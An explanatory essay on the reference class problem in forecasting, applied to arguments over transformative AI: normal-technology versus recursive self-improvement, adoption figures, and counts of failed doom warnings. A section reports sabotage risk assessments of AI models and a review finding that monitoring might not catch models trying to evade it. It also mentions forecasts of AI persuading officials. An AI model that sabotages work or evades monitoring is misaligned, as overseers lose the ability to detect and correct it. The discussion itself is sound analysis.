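# Motivated choice of reference classes in arguments about transformative AI

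## What is a reference class, and why is there no automatic way to choose one?

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of some outcome in a new case. Insurers use reference classes to price policies, and doctors use them to make prognoses. People also use them to argue about whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will end in disaster for humanity. Someone who groups it with earlier technologies, such as railways and electricity, finds many inventions that alarmed people but left humanity intact, and concludes that disaster is very unlikely. Another person might group it with arrivals of a more capable species, think of the many animals that died out after humans reached their continent, and conclude that disaster is quite likely. They can disagree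 this much even if both have their facts right.

The share of cases in a reference class in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for deciding which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It leaves room for motivated choice: selecting a reference class, knowingly or not, because of the answer it gives. The problem is much older than AI, and most of what people know about it comes from insurance, medicine and the planning of projects. (The phrase "reference class" has a separate meaning in the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from one's own place in the order of human births; forecasting from past cases does not involve that meaning.)

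### The form of the inference

Logicians call the underlying argument a statistical syllogism:

- A share p of Fs are G.
- This is an F.
- So the chance that this is G is p.

If 2% of the flights on a route arrive more than three hours late, and a traveller knows only that tomorrow's flight is on that route, 2% is a sensible estimate of the chance that it will be that late. The reference class here is the flights on that route. Choosing a reference class becomes harder when the traveller knows something else, for instance that the flight leaves in the evening.

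Two statistical statements can both be true and still support very different estimates for someone to whom both apply. Ordinary deduction doesn't have this problem, because general statements that are true without exception can never lead to contradictory conclusions about the same person.

An invented case makes this concrete. Lena has signed up for an evening course in accounting, and two of her friends disagree about whether she will finish it. The college has records of its past students:

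| Past students | Enrolled | Finished | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| With a full-time job | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| With a university degree | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Lena has a full-time job and a degree, so she belongs in every row. The friend who expects her to finish mentions her degree and the other friend mentions her job, and neither says anything false.

We could look up students who had both a job and a degree, but suppose there were only five of them and the college never recorded the combination. Among all degree-holders, 45 finished and five dropped out. If the five who dropped out were the five with jobs, nobody like Lena has ever finished. If the five with jobs were all among the 45 who finished, everybody like her has. The table is compatible with both. Averaging the three rates gives about 62%, but that number doesn't describe any group of students.

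### Venn's travellers and Reichenbach's rule

The English logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century. He thought it fairly harmless when the classes are nested, as men of thirty are within men and men within mammals. The forecaster should then use the narrowest class that still has enough records to give stable figures. Classes that only partly overlap troubled him more. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and an Englishman with consumption is deciding whether to go. Venn granted that anyone forced to decide would use the figure for consumptives, since the disease probably affects the man's health more than his birthplace does. But that judgment depends on knowledge of causes, which the figures don't supply, and Venn thought the figures alone could not answer the question.

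He also noticed that an insurance office could charge such travellers at either rate and still be right on average, as long as they kept arriving in the same proportions. This could not last long, because the consumptive Englishmen would discover that they paid less by presenting themselves as consumptives. Once they all did so, the English table would no longer fit the people still insured under it. These customers would be choosing the class with the lower rate without lying, since they belong to both.

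In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher of science who named the problem, proposed choosing the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For a man of forty with tuberculosis, that class is men of forty with tuberculosis, and a careful doctor will narrow it further by taking an X-ray. Features that don't change the rate don't count, so the doctor can ignore the first letter of the patient's surname.

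Reichenbach argued for narrower reference classes on the grounds that a person who uses them will win more bets over a long series. If an event happens in half of all cases, a person who always bets on it wins half the time. Now suppose the cases divide into two equal groups, and the event happens in a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other. A person who can tell the groups apart can bet against the event in the first and for it in the second, and win 75% of the time.

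The rule works when each narrower class lies inside the previous one. It gives no answer for Lena, because students with jobs and students with degrees are both narrower classes than students in general, and neither contains the other. Adding more traits soon leaves too few records, since the class of people like Lena in every respect contains only Lena. Somebody therefore has to decide how many cases are enough to be "reliable" and how much similarity to give up to get them.

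The same difficulty quickly arises with AI. One could narrow "new technologies" to those with uses in every industry, those that can act without a human operator, or those whose makers do not fully understand how they work. Each choice is defensible and produces a different short list. Applying all three leaves only AI, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

Philosophers have tried to repair the rule. Wesley Salmon proposed in 1977 that a proper reference class is one whose rate stays the same however the class is subdivided. A forecaster would want such a class, but no finite set of records can confirm that the rate holds for every possible subdivision. A more practical proposal is to match cases on all the features that make a measurable difference to the outcome. A valuer pricing a house would count the bathrooms and ignore the owner's eye colour, but would need enough past sales to see which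 features matter. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, Thorn (2019) considers the hard case where the rates in two overlapping classes are known precisely but the rate in the overlap is not, and argues that a reasonable inference is often still possible. This method requires accurate rates for both classes, whereas the dispute over AI is largely about which classes deserve consideration, and several of the candidates have no accurate rate.

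Reichenbach held that a single event has no probability of its own, and that a forecast about it is a wager whose weight comes from a reference class. Even if the event never recurs, he argued, the wager is one of the many decisions a person makes in life, and choosing the better-supported bet is the best policy over all of them. This is a decent reason to act on a base rate for an unrepeatable event, but it doesn't help us find the base rate.

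### Why treating probability as belief does not avoid it

Choosing a reference class may seem to be a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. Many writers on AI are Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief. They start from a prior (the probability assigned before considering evidence specific to the case) and revise it as evidence comes in. On this view, a degree of belief about AI seems to involve no reference class.

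The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that each of the main rival accounts of probability has a version of the problem. The classical account divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, so the result depends on how one splits up the possibilities. Logical accounts make probability a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, so the result depends on which evidence one includes. Propensity accounts treat probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so somebody has to specify which features define the set-up.

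Hájek posed a dilemma for believers in subjective probability. If the only requirement is that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another, the reference class problem disappears, but there is no longer any reason to prefer one number to another. A prior of one in a million is as acceptable as a prior of nine in ten, and it is unclear why anyone should use such numbers to guide decisions. If beliefs should also respect known frequencies, the believer has to choose which group's frequencies to use, and so faces the same problem as Lena's friends. Hájek thought that part of the puzzle goes away if one accepts that every probability is relative to some condition, so that "the probability that Lena finishes" is an incomplete phrase, like "the distance to Paris". He conceded that a practical problem remains, because a person still has to decide which condition to act on.

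Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should read probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief, partly to avoid problems like that of choosing a reference class. Devanesan (2023) replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misses the real issue, which is deciding what objective considerations a judgement about the patient should rest on. Likewise, an AI forecaster who sets a 1% prior for catastrophe on the grounds that new technologies have rarely caused one has chosen a reference class, whatever theory of probability they hold.

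### What large numbers of predictions can settle

Insurers and hospitals face this problem every day and seem to manage. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains why, and also shows fairly precisely where that reassurance stops applying.

They consider a hospital that uses a statistical model to predict, for each of thousands of patients, the chance of readmission within twelve weeks. Because a single patient either comes back or does not, the hospital can check the predictions only for a group, by comparing their average with the share of patients who returned. If the two differ by more than some small margin, the model is wrong about that group. Computer scientists already had a method for correcting a model until it passes this test on any given list of groups.

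Two models might both pass on every group anyone has thought of and still disagree about many patients. The hospital would then have equally good grounds for following either model when deciding where to send a nurse. Roth and Tolbert propose using the disagreement itself as a new reference class. The hospital collects the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher chance of returning than the second does. There might be 2,000 of them, with an average prediction of 40% from the first model and 20% from the second. The hospital then counts how many returned. The true share cannot be close to both 40% and 20%, so at least one model fails on this group, and the hospital can correct it.

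Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predictions and outcomes. That score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, which happens only when the two models agree about nearly everyone. If ε is the amount of disagreement we will tolerate, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to 1/ε³. According to Roth and Tolbert, if two models each have a squared error of 0.1 or less, about 800 rounds and 34,000 records are enough, with 95% confidence, to bring them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of patients. Both models end up at least as accurate as they began.

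With plenty of data, two well-supported models cannot keep disagreeing about many people. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that this does not solve the problem for a single individual. The method needs many cases on which the models disagree and whose outcomes are known. When one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%, they disagree about a single event that has not happened, so there are no outcomes to count.

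### The outside view

The strongest case for reasoning from reference classes comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two ways of making a forecast. In the internal approach, now usually called the inside view, the forecaster works from the details and causes of the case at hand. In the external approach, now usually called the outside view, the forecaster sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out.

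In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other groups had fared from the same point. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Minutes earlier, his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman warns that so close a match was a fluke, and that a well-chosen class can be expected to give the right general range at most.

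Planners are reliably too optimistic, partly because of wishful thinking. But Kahneman and Tversky observed that people underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it, and explained this mostly by the way small risks add up. A plan succeeds on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and although each possible mishap is unlikely, there are many of them. With ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. People don't add up these risks when they picture a project, and they can't picture mishaps they haven't thought of, but the record of similar projects already includes such mishaps. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes the same error to a strong tendency to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

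Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the details away. They proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards one's intuitive estimate only as far as one's record of predicting such things justifies:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0, for a forecaster whose hunches are worthless, to 1, for one who is always right. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of that type sell 4,000 on average, and r is 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 8,800. If the editor instead used earlier books by the same author, and those had averaged 10,000, the forecast would be 11,200. The class average has a weight of 1 − r, so the harder a subject is to predict, the more the forecast depends on the class. Kahneman and Tversky knew that choosing a class was a judgement.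 They described a trade-off between a broad class with plenty of data and a narrow one that resembles the case, and offered no formula for making it.

They also said that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically. Later evidence on the underlying idea is encouraging, within a certain range. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished such work. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies big construction projects, built a database of them that planners now use to adjust cost estimates. In *The outside view*, Collins cites a typical overestimate of 51% in demand forecasts for rail projects.

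In each of these successes, there were many earlier cases with recorded outcomes, and the new case came about in much the same way as the old ones. Kahneman and Tversky's remarks on confidence support this. When people gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 98% of the time, the value typically fell outside in more than a quarter of cases. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their ranges were about as reliable as they claimed. They see the same patterns repeatedly and find out the next day whether they were right.

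People now use "outside view" more loosely than this. *inside outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as an estimate from a class of roughly similar previous cases and adds that the possible meaning has since expanded. For example, people may call a comparison of AI with the atomic bomb an outside view, but it is an analogy, meaning a comparison with one or a few past cases that are too few or too loosely similar to yield a base rate. An analogy may reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but it cannot supply a percentage. Kahneman and Tversky described some problems as "essentially unique", meaning that little or no record of similar cases exists and an expert can rely only on the details of the problem. Their examples in 1977 were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. People disagree about whether transformative AI is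 one of these problems.

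## What follows if AI is counted among past technologies?

If AI belongs with electricity, computers and the internet, it will probably change the world a great deal, but over decades, giving people time to adjust. Many economists and historians lean toward this view. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) points out that railways and steam engines once raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as today's, and advises readers to be wary of extreme predictions.

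Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for counting AI among past technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they can accept that AI is transformative. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species".

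Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, and people and firms decide to use them. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the products, and most of the economic effect comes from this last stage. A better model speeds up only the first stage. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that "there is a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact", and people can intervene at many points along it.

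### Forty years of electric motors

Electrification is the favourite example. American power stations began selling current in the early 1880s, but factories saw most of the benefit only in the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts the delay at 40 years. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen gives the same figure for the time it took the United States to distribute electricity well.

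Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays where mistakes can have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safer before they could collect more experience on the road. New medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, which faster computers do little to shorten. They also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool, meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, missed two thirds of the cases.

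This argument relies on more than a base rate. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and say that their thesis is a causal account which many readers find "almost tautological". A causal account helps because only a handful of technologies have reshaped whole economies, and a 40-year lag in one or two of them would be weak evidence by itself. If we know why the lag occurred, we can check whether AI faces the same obstacles. But the history then supports the forecast only to the extent that those obstacles remain.

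People who agree on the class can still choose different members of it. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison, but wants to give equal weight to two others. One is the great rise in productivity after the Second World War, which came without radical new technologies. The other is the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies by what happens to growth once everyone has them. The light bulb raised output but added no further growth after that. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. We can count AI as a technology without knowing which of these it will resemble.

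### Where to draw the boundary

The reference class can be as wide as all inventions or as narrow as the few that can kill millions of people. The forecast depends heavily on which one we use.

| Class | Speed | Jobs | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions | Varies enormously; many never catch on | Usually little effect | Almost never |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Decades | Some occupations shrink, others grow | Serious harm, but humanity survives |
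| Dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens | Sometimes a few years from discovery to use | Little guidance | Mass killing has happened, and worse is possible |

The widest class, all past technologies, is the most reassuring about catastrophe, but much of that reassurance comes from including things like toothbrushes and zips, which nobody expected to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use this class. A later section works out the numbers people have drawn from it.

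A more natural comparison is with general-purpose technologies, which find uses throughout the economy and prompt many further inventions. Narayanan's examples of their effects on jobs are encouraging. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would soon almost disappear, but there are now more of them. Translators have kept their jobs even though translation software was close to human quality nearly ten years ago.

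Farming is a less encouraging precedent. An economic historian writing in *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* always brings up agriculture when asked what automation might look like. About four in ten American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty are today. Total employment still grew, so farming supports optimism about whether there will be work but pessimism about whether a particular occupation will last. Anyone who mentions only the tellers or only the farmhands is selecting half of the record. Narayanan himself does not rule out very large changes. The summary of his seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously".

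Societies did not always adapt well to past technologies. The industrial revolution brought child labour and filthy cities, and the coal that powered it began to warm the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have similar drawbacks, including inequality. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to absorb shocks that nobody can predict.

The argument from slow diffusion is weakest for dangerous technologies. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed two cities with it in August 1945. Businesses didn't have to rearrange their factories first, and consumers didn't have to change their habits. Slow diffusion delays a technology's benefits and the harms that come from widespread use, but it gives much less protection against harm that one government or laboratory can do alone.

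Narayanan rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because, he argues, no single milestone in a lab will deliver AI's economic rewards. That is a good answer to people who want their country to win a race for wealth, but it doesn't address the worry about weapons, which can kill people without raising anyone's productivity. On misuse, he and Kapoor argue for defences outside the model. Their example is phishing, where email filters and browser warnings help more than restrictions on who can compose an email. It is much less clear what the equivalent defence against an engineered pathogen would be.

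The class of dangerous technologies doesn't give a firm number either. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is short and includes some close calls. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

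People can use different reference classes for different questions about AI. Electricity may be the best guide to how soon AI will raise productivity, while nuclear weapons may be a better guide to how quickly a government might use AI to do harm. People often argue that AI's economic effects will be slow, then mistakenly treat that forecast as reassurance about catastrophe.

### Machines that build their successors

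The main objection to all these comparisons is that no earlier technology, including the dynamo, could act on its own or improve itself. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that we may soon have an AI system "smart enough to develop its own successor", which would start recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its scenario *AI 2027* around this possibility and replied to Narayanan and Kapoor at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks most claims about what AI can't do will be irrelevant to the resulting systems. The loop would begin inside AI companies, where the usual obstacles hardly exist because the companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and have every reason to use their latest models at once. Their systems could then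 help to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

The group also disputes that the need for real-world experience puts a firm limit on how fast AI can progress. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, while teenagers learn to drive in a few months, probably because they learn more from each hour of practice. Future AI may also learn more from each hour than today's does. The group doesn't expect a sudden jump, but it thinks progress could be very fast and still continuous.

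The group compares people who dismiss the danger with those who looked at the coronavirus in early March 2020 and reasoned that the world rarely changes very fast. It asks whether it is unfair to mention COVID and leave out scares that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It answers that it only wants people to act on their best judgement when they are uncertain. That's reasonable advice, but the COVID example doesn't show how often alarming extrapolations come true.

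Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't remove the bottlenecks that matter, because these are outside the AI system. For example, new drugs would still need clinical trials even if a model could rewrite its own code. In his July talk, Narayanan added that "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range. At one extreme, a model proposes changes to its own design and keeps those that score better, which software has done in a limited way for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He thinks the first may come soon but wouldn't automatically lead to the second.

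They admit in a footnote to the guide that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives.

In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, work on their own and adapt to new situations at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. The three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it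 to take much longer because they think AI can reach that level only through long experience of real work.

So both camps accept the comparison with electricity up to a certain level of ability, and both abandon it if AI passes that level soon. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) likewise reduces the dispute to whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. The history of electricity can't settle this, because electricity was never going to do everything people do, so the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves.

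AI has progressed faster than either side expected. According to the joint statement, AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that they predicted slow effects, not slow progress in the lab. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Still, in July Narayanan named creativity as one of the main things separating AI from human researchers, and that barrier now looks weaker.

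### Is AI spreading slowly?

The two camps also disagree about current AI adoption, largely because they count different things. The AI Futures Project counts users, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to write code. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that doctors and lawyers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to approve it.

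Narayanan and Kapoor measure how much people use AI, and for what. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The economist Brad DeLong reports in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that 1% of firms describe their use of AI as mature.

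Some of these figures are now two years old, which is a long time in this field. The AI Futures Project suggested that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it, and by that measure adoption is extremely fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Electric utilities did not grow that fast, but revenue doesn't show whether customers have reorganised their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is the slow part.

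AI research matters most here because the objection depends on what happens inside the labs, and adoption at OpenAI has not taken decades. The company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, working without help, completed about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

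The same report gives some support to the other side. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. When only part of a job speeds up, the rest can limit how fast the whole job gets done. Kirgis and colleagues found a related problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

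The slow-adoption thesis therefore holds up reasonably well for the economy as a whole but badly for AI companies, a difference that an economy-wide average would hide. If AI self-improvement is possible, it requires fast adoption only at those companies.

One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the figures on working hours wrong.

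### Past AI systems as a class

A narrower reference class, containing only earlier AI systems, avoids the question of whether AI resembles electricity. Companies have released many powerful models, and although some have misbehaved, none has caused a global catastrophe. This record may seem like evidence that the next model won't cause one either.

Anthropic has tried to assess this risk directly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models from summer 2025 would, acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) from very low to low, though it said the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

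METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the newer assessment in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

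If AI models have been safe because they were too weak to do great harm, then a long record of safe models mostly confirms that weak models are safe. People would like to use this record to forecast the safety of new models, but each new model is supposed to be stronger than those in the record. Similarly, if a footbridge has carried cyclists for ten years without trouble, there is good reason to expect it to carry another cyclist tomorrow, but little reason to expect it to carry a lorry. The bridge may have held only because the loads were light, and another thousand cyclists wouldn't rule that out.

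Reichenbach's advice to prefer the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help here. Past AI systems are a narrower class than past technologies, and they resemble the next system much more than a dynamo does. But they differ from the next system in the feature that, according to METR, did most to keep the risk low.

The record would be better evidence about more capable models if past models had been safe for a reason that still holds as ability increases, such as monitoring that reliably caught models even when they tried to evade it. But METR's review concluded that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic did at least apply its 2025 assessment to future models only if they fell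 within a stated scope.

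## What follows if warnings about AI are counted among failed predictions?

One can compare warnings about AI with other warnings, instead of comparing AI with other machines. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it has not ended. If warnings about AI belong with those predictions, their base rate of success seems to be zero.

The LessWrong user taw gave the plainest version of this argument, aimed at belief in the singularity, a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that life changes beyond recognition. Taw argued that the outside view, which judges a belief by how similar beliefs have fared, is far more reliable than reasoning from details. According to taw, beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge class with a success rate of 0%, and beliefs in almost all-powerful beings have done no better. Taw concluded that the singularity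 is very improbable. Anyone who disagreed could try to find a convincing class in which the singularity looks likely, or show that the outside view fails badly for questions of this kind.

Recent versions of this argument mostly cite modern predictions instead of religious prophecies. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) likens people who fear AI to a "millenarian death cult" and to the writers around 1970 who forecast worldwide famine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) treats AI as the latest object of "cosmic alarmism", a habit earlier directed at nuclear war, Japan, China and terrorism. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that fear of AI follows a long line of scares that were all mistaken.

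A success rate of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any class defined by something that has never happened has a rate of zero. In 1902, attempts at powered, heavier-than-air flight also had a success rate of zero. The method works against taw's side too, since people who expected life to go on much as before have been wrong over any long stretch of history. Farming and industry each produced what earlier people would have called a new world. Taw could reply that the class contains predictions, not events, and that hardly anyone predicted the industrial revolution. That's fair, but then the record measures how well people predict such changes, which can happen even if no one predicts them.

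### Who made the list?

Ben Landau-Taylor, who is himself sceptical of AI doom, looked for earlier predictions of technological doom. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), he reports no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until just after the First World War, even though trains and electric lights had been transforming cities for decades. Some Victorians did worry that railway travel drove passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear. His finding contradicts the common assumption that every new technology had its doomsayers, which appears in a summary in the Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026).

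This leaves a short list: modern weapons, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Some of these cases are still open. A nuclear war could happen next year, so a warning about one has not failed merely because no war has happened yet. Lewis partly admits this when he exempts nuclear weapons from his list of imaginary catastrophes and says they posed a real threat to human existence.

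People who collect past panics usually do so to make a point. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), published by Pessimists Archive, a project that gathers old alarms about new inventions, pairs the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb* (1968). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to someone who argued that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will too. He points out that we learn almost nothing from one more example if we know that someone went looking for false alarms, because we already knew that some existed. A useful rule of thumb would require showing that panics are more common than dangers people ignored, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this.

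The closest thing to a count of false alarms covers warnings about health and the environment. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, most of them from four publications. They found that only four were false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled.

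Four in 88 is too low for our purposes, though. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often governments regulate needlessly, so they left out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that under the criteria in an earlier version of the study, some risks counted as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The critics' list was biased towards false alarms, but the recount may have undercounted them.

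### What counts as a failure?

Even people who agree on a list can get different base rates from it. Here are six well-known warnings, judged in two ways.

| Warning | Did it come true as stated? | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|
| 1932: the next war will wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air | No | Yes; bombers wrecked London, Dresden and many other cities |
| 1968: mass starvation in the 1970s | No | Disputed |
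| 1974: gases in spray cans will destroy the ozone layer | Partly | Yes; governments phased the gases out |
| 1979: a nuclear world war is unavoidable | No | Yes |
| 1990s: computers will fail when the year 2000 arrives | No | Yes; programmers spent years on repairs |
| 2019: the next pandemic will quickly kill tens of millions | Nearly | Yes |

Someone who uses the middle column strictly gets a success rate of zero. Someone who uses the right-hand column gets five out of six. (The six aren't a random sample, and it would be easy to find six others that failed on both counts.)

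Lewis uses the strict rule and lists the 2019 warning as a failure because COVID-19 killed seven million people over three years. That figure includes only confirmed deaths; the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Most people would consider the warning close enough to count as a good forecast.

Averted disasters are the hardest cases to classify when counting failed predictions. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses because industry cleaned up the smog and rivers at a cost rich countries could afford. He also says in Palladium that most of those countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. He is right that the gloomiest writers underestimated what societies could do, but those countries passed the laws partly because of the warnings. He lists acid rain as a solved problem, while Hansen and Tickner count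 it as a real risk because American government scientists found damage to mountain forests. Both descriptions are accurate. If governments restrict AI in response to warnings and nothing terrible happens, a future critic could add AI to the list of panics in the same way.

The count also depends on whose version of a warning is used. Landau-Taylor says that careful authors present a scenario as one possibility among several, and then activists, journalists and novelists drop the qualifications. The AI Futures Project had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for AI to reach human level, and that its forecasters' median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. If AI has not reached human level by the end of 2027, some people will surely count the scenario as a failed prediction anyway.

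The usual suspicion is that people remember failed warnings better than correct ones, because a warning that works leaves no disaster to remember, and when a correct warning is ignored, people remember the disaster more than the warning. But sceptics complain of the opposite. Lewis says that most failed predictions of doom "have been discreetly forgotten", and Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. Both effects probably exist, and nobody seems to have measured which is larger.

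### Why nobody finds an extinction in the records

The failure rate of human extinction warnings is also poor evidence about the true risk, because anyone alive to check will find that it is 100%. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets where scientists give ten warnings, one after another, about dangerous inventions. If each invention has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so roughly 107 planets survive. If the chance is only 1% each time, about 904 survive. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets find the same record of ten warnings and no extinctions.

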